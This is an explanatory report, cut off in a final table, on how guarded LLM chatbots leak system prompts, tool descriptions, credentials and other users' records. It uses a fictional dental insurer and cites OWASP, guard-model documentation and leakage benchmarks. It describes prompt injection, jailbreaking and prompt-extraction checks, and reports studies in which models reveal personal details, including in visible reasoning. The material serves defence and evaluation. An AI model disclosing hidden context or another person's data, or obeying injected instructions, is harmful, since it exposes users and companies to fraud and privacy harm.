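# Information leakage in guarded LLM applications and how it is tested

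## What is a guarded chatbot application, and what information can it give away?

A guarded chatbot application is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to answer people and runs separate checks, called guardrails or rails, on the model's input and output. Companies use them for customer support and to help their own staff. The model often comes from an outside supplier, and the company adds mostly information: instructions, documents, customer records and connections to internal systems. The chatbot would be of little use without that information, but any of it can leak, meaning that it reaches someone who is not entitled to it.

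Many guardrails check for something other than leaked information. A topical rail keeps a conversation within permitted subjects, and a moderation rail blocks harmful content such as hate, violence or sexual material. A polite, on-topic reply can pass both and still contain a stranger's medical history. A separate sensitive-data rail can detect personal data or secrets and mask or block them, but not every application has one.

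Take a fictional dental insurer, Larkfield Dental, whose members, staff and records are all invented. Larkfield runs a support chatbot for signed-in members, with these parts:

- A system prompt: the developer's instructions, which the application places before the member's messages and does not normally display. Larkfield's sets the tone, tells the model to discuss only the signed-in member's claims, and mentions that the company pays claims under $400 without human review.
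- Policy documents: a public benefits booklet and an internal handbook for claims staff.
- Claim notes: free-text remarks that staff write about individual claims, often with details of a member's health or finances.
- A claim-lookup tool, which takes a claim number and returns the matching record from the claims database.
- A topical rail, which turns away messages about anything except dental insurance.
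- A moderation rail, which checks both messages and replies.

Larkfield has no sensitive-data rail. Its lookup tool returns the claim for any claim number it receives, because the developers relied on the system prompt to stop members from seeing each other's records.

### One message, from question to reply

Maya Ortiz, a Larkfield member, signs in and asks why Larkfield paid only half the bill for her crown. Her message passes through several stages before she gets an answer, and each stage can include a check. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a documentation page for its NeMo Guardrails software library, sorts guardrails, or "rails", by where they act: input, retrieval, dialog, execution and output.

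Input rails run before the application calls the model. They commonly check content safety, control topics, mask personal data and detect jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules). Larkfield runs its topical and moderation rails at this stage. Maya's question is about dental insurance and contains nothing offensive, so it passes both.

The application then searches for text that could help with the answer. This step is called retrieval, and the whole technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software turns the question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and picks the stored passages whose embeddings are closest to it. A passage can be close in meaning to the question even if the user isn't allowed to see it. Larkfield keeps every member's claim notes in one index, so a note about another member's crown may match Maya's question just as closely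 as a note about her own. A retrieval rail can filter or validate passages before they reach the model, but Larkfield doesn't have one.

The application then combines the system prompt, the retrieved passages, descriptions of the available tools, the earlier conversation and Maya's question into one text and sends it to the model. The parts Maya cannot see are called the hidden context. In other applications, the hidden context also includes memory, which consists of details saved from past sessions.

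The model may answer at once, or it may request a tool by producing a short structured text with the tool's name and, in this case, a claim number. The application runs the lookup, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Execution rails check the tool's arguments and results. Larkfield could enforce a rule that the claim must belong to the signed-in member, either in these rails or inside the tool, but it does neither.

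Output rails act on the finished reply. NVIDIA lists response filtering, fact checking and removal of sensitive data as common uses. Larkfield's only output rail is the moderation rail. Maya reads that her plan covers crowns at 50 percent, and the application saves the exchange in a log.

Dialog rails steer a conversation over several turns, so they have no single place in this sequence. A dialog rail might, for example, require the chatbot to confirm a member's identity before discussing a claim.

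According to NVIDIA, input and output rails are the most common. Much of the private material in an application like Larkfield's enters after the input rail has run, through retrieval and tool results. If the application has only these two rails, only the output rail can detect that material.

### What can leak, and who receives it

Anyone who can open the chat window, including a competitor or a fraudster, might obtain the system prompt. The harm depends on what the developers wrote in it. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of a list of ten risks to LLM applications from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), gives the example of a bank whose chatbot instructions include a daily transaction limit of $5,000 and a total loan limit of $10,000. An attacker who learns those limits can look for ways around them. Similarly, a dishonest dentist who knew Larkfield's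 $400 threshold could keep invented claims just below it. OWASP also lists filtering criteria and user roles as information a prompt can reveal, and advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret.

Leaked tool descriptions can help an attacker, even though they look harmless. The hidden context includes each tool's name, purpose and parameters because the model needs them to request the tool. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the security training vendor SecureFlag, includes a case in which an attacker obtains only these descriptions. The attacker gets no password and no rule visibly fails, but the attacker now has specific tools and parameters to target. In another of SecureFlag's cases, a support chatbot's instructions contain the code for a premium customer tier and the name of the software agent that serves it. An outsider who learns both can pose as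 a premium customer.

Credentials are the simplest kind of information to judge, because no user of a support chatbot is entitled to them. They include passwords, access tokens and the keys that programs use to identify themselves to each other. A developer who pastes a database password into a system prompt or tool description gives the model access to it. In OWASP's scenario, the prompt leaks and the attacker uses the credentials elsewhere. The guardrails cannot prevent that use, because the attacker no longer needs the chatbot.

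A chatbot can reveal retrieved documents to people who weren't meant to read them. A Larkfield member, or a rival insurer with an ordinary membership, might receive passages from the claims handbook. The risk is greater when one installation serves many client companies, an arrangement called multi-tenancy. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, includes a warning that an attacker can sometimes work out what another customer's documents contain, even though the system checks who each user is.

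Leaking other users' data does the most direct harm to individuals. The recipient could be a stranger, but a note about a missed payment or a medical condition means much more to a former spouse, a colleague or an employer. The company may also face regulators. The leaked data may come from users' own messages rather than a database. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, this typically happens when users accidentally enter personal, financial or login details and the system later exposes them in conversation.

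Unlike everything above, training data can leak without being in the context, because a model can sometimes reproduce passages from the text it was trained on. If Larkfield had trained its model further on old support transcripts, the model could reveal a member's details without any retrieval or lookup, and access controls on the claims database would not prevent this. Anyone who can query the model could receive the data, and the people it describes may never have used the chatbot.

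### Leaks, injections, jailbreaks and breaches

News reports often use these words interchangeably. A leak is an outcome in which information reaches someone who should not have it, and it can happen without an attacker. Suppose Maya asks about her crown, and the chatbot retrieves a claim note on another member, Daniel Reyes, and mentions his payment plan in its reply. Larkfield has leaked Daniel's data, even though Maya did nothing wrong and may not notice.

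Prompt injection is one cause of leaks. Infosecurity Magazine defines it as input, from a legitimate or malicious user, that alters the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend. The input can also come from a document that the chatbot retrieves. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, another security company, that the weakness is architectural. The model's context contains both instructions and data, and nothing reliably separates them, so each countermeasure makes an injection less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out. An injection may also have effects other than a leak, such as making the chatbot promise a refund that Larkfield does not owe.

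Jailbreaking is an attempt to get around the model's safety rules, usually to obtain content the model would otherwise refuse to write. If a member gets Larkfield's chatbot to produce a violent story, the moderation rail has failed, but nobody's records have leaked. Some writers treat jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

In an ordinary database breach, the intruder bypasses the chatbot, for example with a stolen password, and copies the claims table, so the chat log contains nothing unusual. A chatbot leak can also lead to such a breach if the chatbot reveals the database password.

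### When a disclosure is proper

The same reply can be a leak in one session and acceptable in another. A chatbot may discuss Daniel's payment plan in Daniel's own session, but not in Maya's. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave an influential account of this in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). People share information in a particular setting, such as a clinic or a bank, which has norms about where the information may go next. On her view, a disclosure respects privacy when it follows those norms. Whether it does depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence or with consent.

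Whether someone should see a claim note depends on who they are and why they want it. If a note records that Maya takes blood thinners, her oral surgeon should have that information before an extraction because it affects bleeding. Maya can ask for it too, but her employer should not get it, even if the employer pays for the plan. Even within Larkfield, a nurse reviewing the extraction has a reason to read the note, but a marketing team choosing whom to send a brochure does not.

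Anyone who tests for leaks therefore needs to know who was signed in and what that person was entitled to see, in addition to having the transcript. The norms are sometimes unclear. If Maya's husband holds the family policy and asks what her last visit cost, reasonable people will disagree about whether the chatbot should tell him, and the tester has to choose a rule before scoring the reply. The theory is also about personal information, so it is less useful for the claims handbook or a database password, where the company decides who may have access.

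### From "System Prompt Leakage" to "Hidden Context Exposure"

OWASP's list is a common reference for these risks, and its 2026 edition broadened the entry on hidden material. The new edition's page, dated August 3, 2026, describes updated rankings and research based on thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). The 2025 entry, on system prompt leakage, covered the developer's instructions and any secrets in them. The entry is now called "Hidden Context Exposure". According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the web-security company Invicti that quotes the document, it also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else in the context that the user cannot see. OWASP advises designing "under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable".

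SecureFlag rates the severity of the broader entry from "informational", for context with no secrets or security-relevant logic, to "critical", for context that holds credentials or whose secrecy enforces access rules. Larkfield's instructions on tone belong at the low end. Its rule about discussing only the member's own claims is more serious, because nothing else protects the other members' records, and a person who learned of the rule would know which instruction to defeat.

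Such exposure often matters because of what an attacker can do next. Eric's blog post *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026) describes a diagram in the OWASP document that arranges the ten risks in rings, with points of entry on the outside and final harms at the centre. Hidden context exposure is in the middle ring, among the risks that amplify an attack already under way.

Six of the ten entries relate fairly directly to leakage. The other four are supply chain, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources) and misinformation.

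| Entry in the 2026 list | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Connection with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | Can make a model disclose what its instructions tell it to withhold |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | Covers personal data, confidential business data and credentials |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | Tools or permissions beyond what the task needs put more records within reach |
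| Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | 8 | Covers instructions, tool descriptions and other unseen context |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Retrieval can cross the boundaries between users or client companies |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 | Software that automatically loads links in a reply can carry data out |

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told ReversingLabs that for the 2026 edition the team collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers found that 6,639 of them, about 86 percent, had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote still counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the vote, though a wide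 gap between the two can still change an entry's rank.

According to Invicti, sensitive information disclosure is the only entry on which the practitioner vote and the incident record fully agree, so its second place has better support than opinion alone could give it. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but a ranking by raw incidents would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, is that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if victims rarely found out how an attack worked, or if the classifiers filed injections that exposed customer data under disclosure.

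Public databases are likely to miss many leaks like the one that affected Daniel Reyes, because the person who receives the information may not recognise it and the company may fix the fault quietly. The databases also do not count applications that ran without an incident. They can help to rank risks against one another, but they do not provide a leak rate per conversation or per application.

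## Why do topic and moderation filters let private information through?

Topic and moderation filters let private information through because they don't check who is reading a reply and normally don't receive the information needed to do so.

### What each rail decides

A topical rail compares a message with a description of subjects. Some products work from permitted subjects. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog*, for example, describes topic control as keeping conversations inside predefined boundaries. Others, such as Amazon Bedrock Guardrails from Amazon's cloud division AWS, work from forbidden subjects. A developer can list up to 30 denied topics, each with a name, a definition of at most 200 characters and up to five sample phrases. A bank might deny "investment advice". The service checks prompts and replies against each definition and returns a fixed message when one matches.

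Larkfield could not usefully add "other members' claims" to such a list, because a question about Daniel Reyes's crown has the same subject as a question about Maya's. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* describes a topic as a theme or subject and tells developers not to use one to catch names or types of entity. It also advises against exceptions, which rules out a definition like "all claims except those of the signed-in member".

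A moderation rail sorts text into categories of harm, usually with a classifier, a model trained to assign labels. The service described in OpenAI's documentation page *Moderation* returns an overall flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. Each score is the model's confidence that the text belongs in that category, and the developer decides what to do with it. A sentence about a payment plan should score close to zero on all 13, since it contains no violence, sex, hatred or advice on breaking the law.

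Suppose Larkfield's moderation rail uses OpenAI's categories with a strict threshold. Daniel signs in, types his claim number and asks about its status. Later Maya asks the same question but mistypes a digit of her claim number and enters Daniel's instead. The lookup tool returns Daniel's record to both of them. The table shows the replies in those two sessions and two others. Larkfield checks topics only in incoming messages, so the topical column shows the decision on the message that led to each reply.

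| Signed in | Reply | Topical rail | Moderation rail | Is it a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | "Daniel Reyes missed a payment and is now paying for his crown in six instalments." | Allows | Allows | No. The record is his own. |
| Maya | The same sentence | Allows | Allows | Yes. She receives another member's financial details. |
| Maya | "We paid this quickly because claims under $400 skip human review." | Allows | Allows | Yes. The rule is internal and useful to a fraudster. |
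| Maya | "Your claim covers two front teeth broken in an assault." | Allows | Blocks, as violence | No. The claim is hers. |

The rails stop only one reply, and Maya was entitled to read it. A developer could fix that by raising the threshold for violence, which OpenAI defines as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". But no threshold fixes the problem that Maya can see Daniel's record. Her conversation is identical to Daniel's, down to the claim number, so a filter that receives only the text will treat both the same way. However accurate the classifier is, the filter will either block Daniel from his own record or show that record to Maya.

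Checking the incoming message more closely would not help either, because Maya's message was an ordinary question with a typing error. Input checks often work for harmful content because a harmful request is usually recognizable. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the documentation for a widely used guard model, reports that in some internal tests, filtering inputs reduced safety violations more than filtering outputs did, though it also caused more refusals.

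### Which guard products have a category for privacy?

Some moderation products do cover personal data, but coverage varies so much between products that a customer learns very little about privacy from being told "we run a moderation model."

| Product | Personal data | Disclosure of the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | No category | No category |
| Meta's Llama Guard 4 | Category S7, "Privacy" | No category |
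| Qwen3Guard | Category "Personally Identifiable Information" | No category for replies. A "jailbreak" label, for users' messages only, covers attempts to override the system prompt |
| Amazon Bedrock's content filters | No category. AWS offers a separate filter for sensitive information | A "prompt leakage" check on users' messages, in the Standard tier only |

Neither OpenAI's moderation categories nor Bedrock's content filter categories include private information. OpenAI's 13 categories are subdivisions of harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence. For Bedrock, AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks.

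Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, has 14 categories, 13 of them from a hazard taxonomy by the industry consortium MLCommons. Its privacy category covers replies with sensitive, nonpublic personal information "that could undermine someone's physical, digital, or financial security". This definition depends on the information and the harm it could do, but not on who receives it. A home address given to a stalker clearly qualifies. Daniel's missed payment is harder to classify. It could embarrass him, and a fraudster could use it in a convincing phone call, but reasonable annotators might disagree about whether it threatens his financial security. If the classifier flags the sentence, it should also flag it in Daniel's own session.

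The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of guard models from Alibaba, comes closer to the idea of a leak. Its category covers "unauthorized sharing or disclosure" of details such as names, medical records, financial details and account passwords. Qwen3Guard's instructions contain the task, safety policy, categories, dialogue and required output format, plus criteria for spotting refusals when it judges a reply, but they have no field for what the user is allowed to see. The classifier therefore has to infer authorization from the wording of the conversation, which works when a user openly asks for a stranger's phone number but fails when Maya mistypes a digit.

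Qwen3Guard also has a label between safe and unsafe, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness may depend on context. The Qwen Team's method for producing this label does not consider who receives the content, which is the context that matters for Daniel's record. They split the training data in two and trained a strict and a loose classifier on each half by changing the proportion of safe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and items on which the two disagreed became controversial. A developer can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict) or safe (loose). If one setting applies to the whole chatbot, the strict setting could block Daniel and the loose one could let Maya through.

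Larkfield's $400 rule is not about a person, so none of the privacy categories would obviously catch it. Llama Guard 4 has a category for violations of third parties' intellectual property, and Qwen3Guard has one for copyright, whose examples include novels, scripts and lyrics. A long extract from the claims handbook might conceivably trigger one of these, but a one-sentence paraphrase of a business rule probably would not.

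Bedrock's check for prompt leakage is the newest of these features. AWS announced it in November 2025 as protection against unintended disclosure (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases*, 2025). According to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, it checks whether the user's prompt is designed to extract the system prompt, the developer's instructions or other confidential settings. When Maya asks why Larkfield paid for her cleaning so quickly, she isn't trying to extract anything, but the reply can still reveal the $400 rule. Developers who use some of Amazon's interfaces must also mark which part of the input came from the user. If they don't, the service does not filter prompt attacks at all.

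A guard model can pass harmful text because it has no category for that kind of harm. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), a set of tests from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, had two guard models judge the same replies to harmful requests. Averaged over 20 chat models, Llama Guard 4 rated 96 percent of the replies safe, while the larger gpt-oss-safeguard-120b rated 75 percent safe. The researchers attribute the gap partly to Llama Guard's threshold and partly to its lack of categories for several of the harms they tested, such as manipulation and harassment, which it tends to label safe. They did not test confidential business information, but a guard with no suitable category may miss it for the same reason.

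A filter that has a privacy category can still miss private information. On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard 4 caught 69 percent of unsafe English replies and wrongly flagged 11 percent of safe ones. Both figures are averages across 13 categories, weighted equally. Meta gives no separate figure for privacy, so a company cannot tell from these results how many disclosures that category would catch.

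### What models do with private documents

If the rails would let a disclosure through, the chat model might still refuse to make it. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, and several that Deniz and colleagues tested refuse harmful requests very reliably. The privacy part of SSP-Bench measured whether the models also refuse to disclose personal data.

The test used medical consultations and legal questions from an existing dataset. A program replaced the personal details in them with invented names, addresses, phone numbers, record numbers and so on, so the researchers knew exactly which values to look for. They then presented each document within one of six tasks, for 5,000 prompts in total, and ran 24 models. A response counted as a leak if any of the targeted details appeared in it word for word. (Exact matching misses reworded disclosures, and the researchers compared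 it with a second scoring method.)

Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld the details most often, in 53.9 percent of prompts, followed by GPT-5 mini at 52.5 percent. The average was 33.4 percent, and the small model Qwen3.5-4B had the lowest rate at 6.6 percent. Results depended more on the task than on the model. In the table, a leak rate is the share of prompts on which a targeted detail appeared.

| Task | Average leak rate, 24 models | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
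|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase a document | 93.9% | 93.4% | 56.1% |
| Extract details from a document | 89.7% | 84.3% | 90.0% |
| Summarise a document | 88.6% | 86.6% | 54.3% |
| Indirect inference | 71.8% | 20.3% | 66.6% |
| Remove personal details | 40.6% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Answer as a database agent | 14.9% | 0.0% | 7.6% |

Deniz and colleagues attribute the results at the top of the table to requests that look harmless. A request to put a patient record in different words is a routine writing task, and nothing in it suggests bad intent. Their results support this explanation. In the paper's safety test, which used harmful requests, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b responded safely 99.4 percent of the time, but it withheld personal details in only 33.1 percent of the privacy prompts. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 99.1 and 15.7 percent. Models trained to refuse harmful requests seem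 to miss harmless-looking requests that expose private information, much as moderation rails do.

Another, simpler reason is that the tasks call for the details. A good paraphrase of a letter normally keeps the writer's name. In the paper's sample items for extraction and redaction, the document is part of the user's own message, so the user has already seen everything in it. Repeating a name to the person who supplied it is often not a leak under Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, because the information has not reached anyone new. The 93.9 percent is better read as a measure of how readily models include personal details from a source text in their output. That behavior becomes dangerous in an application like Larkfield's, where the source text can be a retrieved note about someone else.

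The low figure for database requests also has more than one possible explanation. Deniz and colleagues attribute it to the format, arguing that a structured query prompts the model to apply a privacy policy. But the sample database item also includes a system prompt that binds the model to a strict privacy policy and forbids it to disclose personal information to third parties, while the sample extraction item has only a generic instruction to be helpful. The privacy instruction could therefore account for much of the difference. Giving the paraphrasing task the same policy would test this, but the paper reports no such comparison. If the privacy instruction was responsible, that is somewhat encouraging for developers, although Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, still leaked in 84.9 percent of its database prompts.

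The redaction average is a poor guide to any single model. Ten of the 24 models leaked in under 2 percent of redaction prompts, and all five Qwen 3.5 models leaked in more than 99 percent. In some of the Qwen cases, the final answer left out the names, but the model had already listed them in its visible reasoning.

The researchers tested the models without any rails, so the results cannot be converted into a leak rate for a guarded application. A sensitive-data rail might have masked many of the details. The models were also not the strongest available. The results labeled "GPT-5" and "Claude-4.5" in the paper's tables come from GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller and cheaper versions, which the researchers ran in March and April 2026. But companies use models of that size for customer support, and a company with only topical and moderation rails should not count on such a model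 to keep personal details out of its replies.

### Gaps that a better classifier would not close

Improving the categories would help with some replies. Other weaknesses come from where the rails sit and what reaches them.

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* lists the policies that a developer can configure: content filters, denied topics, word filters, image filters and sensitive information filters. All of these describe content rather than the user's permissions. Maya's case depends on which account is signed in and which claims belong to it, and that information is in Larkfield's login system and claims database. Larkfield could write an extra check that looks it up, but that check would be an access control, which would more naturally go in the lookup tool, before Daniel's record reaches the model.

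Moderation filters that judge one message at a time can miss private information spread across several. The instructions for Llama Guard 4 in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* include the conversation so far but request a verdict on the last message only. Qwen3Guard rates the user's latest query or the assistant's response, with the dialogue as context. Both models can use the history to interpret a message, but neither tracks what the user has learned. Over an afternoon, Larkfield's chatbot might mention that a member had an implant in March, that this member teaches at the local school, and that the claim followed a cycling accident. Each remark is fairly anonymous, but a parent at the school could combine them to identify the member.

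Timing can also defeat a check. Many chatbots stream their replies, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. OpenAI's moderation scores for a streamed reply arrive only after the full text is available, and by then Maya may have read about Daniel's instalments. OpenAI advises developers to look at the scores before showing the output. One version of Qwen3Guard classifies the text piece by piece as it appears, so an application could cut a reply short, but only if the private information fits one of the classifier's categories.

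**Languages.** Llama Guard 4's detection rate falls from 69 percent in English to 43 percent on average across French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Its false alarm rate also falls, from 11 to 3 percent, so it flags less text overall in those languages. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 of them make up about 94 percent of the training data for its main version, and Chinese and English alone make up almost half. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that guardrails are "ineffective" in languages the service does not support. A Larkfield member who writes in an unsupported language may in effect be using an unguarded chatbot.

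Some filters do not check every type of content, or check some types poorly. OpenAI's moderation model does not classify audio. Seven of its 13 categories apply only to text, and an image sent without text receives a score of 0 for each of them, so that 0 does not mean the image is clean. Llama Guard 4 accepts images, but Meta measured a detection rate of 41 percent when a prompt contained one. Dental insurers, for example, handle many scanned forms and X-rays with names printed on them. Bedrock's content filters do not check a model's reasoning, where some of the Qwen models in SSP-Bench put the names. An application that displays the reasoning would need another way to check it.

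**Tool traffic.** OpenAI's moderation covers the arguments a model passes to a tool, and the tool's results, when they appear in the conversation, but not tool names, descriptions or schemas (the formal specifications of a tool's inputs). Bedrock covers less when a model is called through its Converse API, one of the main ways to do so. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, no guardrail filter evaluates tool definitions, the arguments the model generates or the results the application returns. The filters do evaluate prompts, system prompts and the model's replies.

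With that setup, only the output rail could detect Daniel's record, and only if the model used it in a reply. If the model instead copied his details into the arguments of a second tool, such as one that sends emails, no rail would inspect them. The separate filter for personal data has the same limits. In an example from AWS, a model passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file, and the filter does not mask the address. Developers can close this gap by calling the guardrail separately on a tool's parameters before the tool runs and on its results afterwards, as a post on the AWS security blog shows.

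### What these rails are for

The vendors could fairly say that they never offered topic and moderation filters as privacy controls. AWS directs developers who want to catch names to its sensitive-information filter. NVIDIA's catalog has separate entries for content safety, topic control, personal data detection and the security of agents that use tools. OpenAI describes its moderation models as a way to detect harmful content. A company that wants to keep a support chatbot from producing threats or sexual material has good reason to use one.

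There is evidence that moderation filters catch harmful content reasonably well. On seven English benchmarks of harmful prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an average F1 score of 90.0 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) The score is somewhat inflated, because the Qwen Team used the better of the strict and loose settings for each benchmark, while a company has to choose one in advance. Even so, a filter this good would remove a lot of material that no insurer wants in its chat window.

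The rails can also prevent some leaks by accident. Larkfield's topical rail may well block a message that asks about the chatbot's own instructions, because the message has little to do with dental insurance. But the rail offers no protection when the same information comes up in a conversation about a claim, as the $400 rule did.

This is no reason to remove either rail, but Larkfield would be wrong to assume that a reply is fit to send because it passed both. The most obvious addition is a sensitive-data rail, which could at least detect the name in the reply about Daniel's instalments. But it would also detect the name if Daniel asked about them himself, so detection alone would not show whether the reply gave his information to someone else.

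## How well do filters built to find personal data and secrets work?

These filters are good at finding items with a fixed format, such as email addresses, and much worse at finding names, postal addresses and facts stated in ordinary words. A single filter can score anywhere from nearly perfect to nearly zero, depending on the language, the kind of text and who labelled the test data.

### Four ways to find private data

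The simplest method is to search for a fixed pattern, usually written as a regular expression, a short formula that describes the format of a piece of text. For example, the pattern for a US social security number matches three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits. *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, a guide from the software company Red Hat, sets up this pattern and another that looks for words such as "password" and "token". The second pattern blocks the sentence "Here is my password for the system", which reveals no password, but would let through a reply that contained a real password without any of those words.

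Named-entity recognition can find information that has no fixed format. A model trained on labelled text uses the surrounding words to mark each mention of a person, place or organisation. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, combines pattern matching with such a model. GLiNER, a newer family of models, takes category names as part of its input, so a developer can add a category such as "dental record number" without retraining the model.

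Other filters are classifiers trained specifically on private data. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model estimates how likely it is to belong to one of eight categories, such as private names, account numbers and secrets. A second step picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, which helps keep a phone number in one piece. Developers can adjust this step to mark more or less text, but they must train the model further to change the categories.

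The fourth method is an LLM judge, a general language model with written instructions. Red Hat's sample judge receives the user's message and the chatbot's reply and answers yes or no on whether to block the reply. One of its conditions is that the reply contains no personal information. A judge can apply a policy written in plain words, but every check requires another model call.

### Where the filter sits and what masking does

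NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* describes settings for sensitive-data filters on the user's message, retrieved passages and the reply. Each filter can block the text or mask it, which replaces only the private items. For example, in "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", Privacy Filter replaces the name with one label and the address with another.

Suppose Larkfield adds such a filter. If it masks incoming messages, the outside company that runs the model never receives members' details, but the lookup tool can't find a claim whose number the filter has removed. Masking the retrieved notes would keep Daniel's name from the model when Maya asks about her crown, but it would also remove Maya's name from her own notes, so the model might not be able to tell whose note is whose.

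A filter on the reply checks data from every source, including the lookup tool. If it masks the name, Maya would still read that somebody missed a payment and is paying for a crown in six instalments, but this is a much smaller leak unless she can guess who it is. Blocking the whole message is cruder. Red Hat's sample input filter blocks "My name is John Smith", so a chatbot with that setting would reject messages in which customers introduce themselves.

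### How to read a detector's score

Three measures matter most for a filter. Recall is the share of private items that it finds. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags.

Take 10,000 chatbot replies, of which 100 contain private data, and a filter with 80 percent recall and a 2 percent false-positive rate:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
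|---|---|---|
| 100 replies with private data | 80 | 20 |
| 9,900 replies without | 198 | 9,702 |

The filter raises 278 alarms and 80 of them are correct, so its precision is about 29 percent. Precision is this low because the 2 percent false alarm rate applies to the 9,900 replies without private data, while the recall applies to only the 100 replies that contain it. If 1,000 of the 10,000 replies contained private data, the same filter would catch 800 and raise 180 false alarms, and its precision would be about 82 percent.

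A filter's precision on a test set is a poor predictor of its precision in a chatbot that rarely handles private data, because test sets tend to contain a lot of it. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a Russian-language test set in which 79 percent of the examples contain personal data. To measure false alarms, the set includes some areas, such as chats, where half the examples contain none.

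A filter raises fewer false alarms if a developer raises its threshold, the confidence it needs before it flags something, but it also misses more. Hsu and Berlin (2026), two researchers at the technology company Cisco, compared detectors at a strict setting in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*. They set each threshold so that a detector wrongly reported a given kind of data in at most 0.1 percent of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. In the example above, that rate would mean about 10 false alarms instead of 198. The limit applies to each kind separately, so a filter that looks for 12 kinds could still raise false alarms in up to 1.2 percent of conversations. At this setting, Cisco's own detector found 98 percent of the credit card numbers in a multilingual test set, and NVIDIA's version of GLiNER found 69 percent.

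Scores like these depend heavily on the labels. For the same text and detector output, Cisco's detector found 92 percent of the social security numbers in that test set under Hsu and Berlin's new labels, but 24 percent under the original ones. The original labels often count a string as private when nothing around it shows what it is, such as the passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" Hsu and Berlin used the same method to label their detector's training data, which gives it an advantage under their labels. Two other LLMs reviewed a sample of the disputed items from this set and agreed with the new labels about 70 percent of the time.

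### Filters on visible reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some applications display or store it. A model told to keep a detail private may still include it in this reasoning. Larkfield's model might reason that the claim belongs to Daniel Reyes, that he missed a payment, and that Maya must not learn this. Its final answer might then say only that the claim is not hers. If the application shows Maya the reasoning, she can read about the missed payment, and a filter that checks only the final answer will miss the leak.

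In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) measured how often models repeat personal details when they reason in writing. They gave each model one invented detail, such as a phone number, then asked for it back, either with a plain question or with a prompt that called for step-by-step reasoning. They ran each version 100 times for each of 11 types of data. They counted a response as a leak if its reasoning or answer repeated the detail word for word, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. The six models were Claude Opus, OpenAI's o3, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Mixtral, all of which have newer successors.

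On average, 52.3 percent of responses leaked data with the plain question and 86.3 percent did with step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3.3 repeated an email address in 1 of 100 responses without reasoning and in all 100 with it. o3 had the lowest average in both conditions, at 17 percent without reasoning and 64 percent with it.

Reasoning may not explain the whole increase, because the second prompt also required a structured reply with a field for the answer. In a more direct follow-up test, the researchers limited how many tokens five of the models could use for reasoning. The leak rate rose from 39 percent with no reasoning to 57 percent with 138 tokens and 67 percent with 1,035. The rise from 57 to 67 percent came entirely from o3, whose shorter responses often broke off before reaching the detail.

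Neither experiment shows how often the reasoning leaked a detail that the answer withheld, because both counted a leak in either place the same way. The details came from the user's prompt, so the rates, like those in SSP-Bench, mainly measure how readily models repeat details from their input.

The researchers then ran five filters on the reasoned responses:

- a set of fixed rules;
- a simple classifier that relies on which words and word pairs appear;
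- GLiNER2, a named-entity model;
- an LLM judge based on OpenAI's o4-mini;
- an LLM judge based on Claude Opus.

The table shows how many leaks each filter caught in DeepSeek-R1's responses.

| Type of data | Leaks in 100 responses | Fixed rules | Word classifier | GLiNER2 | o4-mini judge | Opus judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
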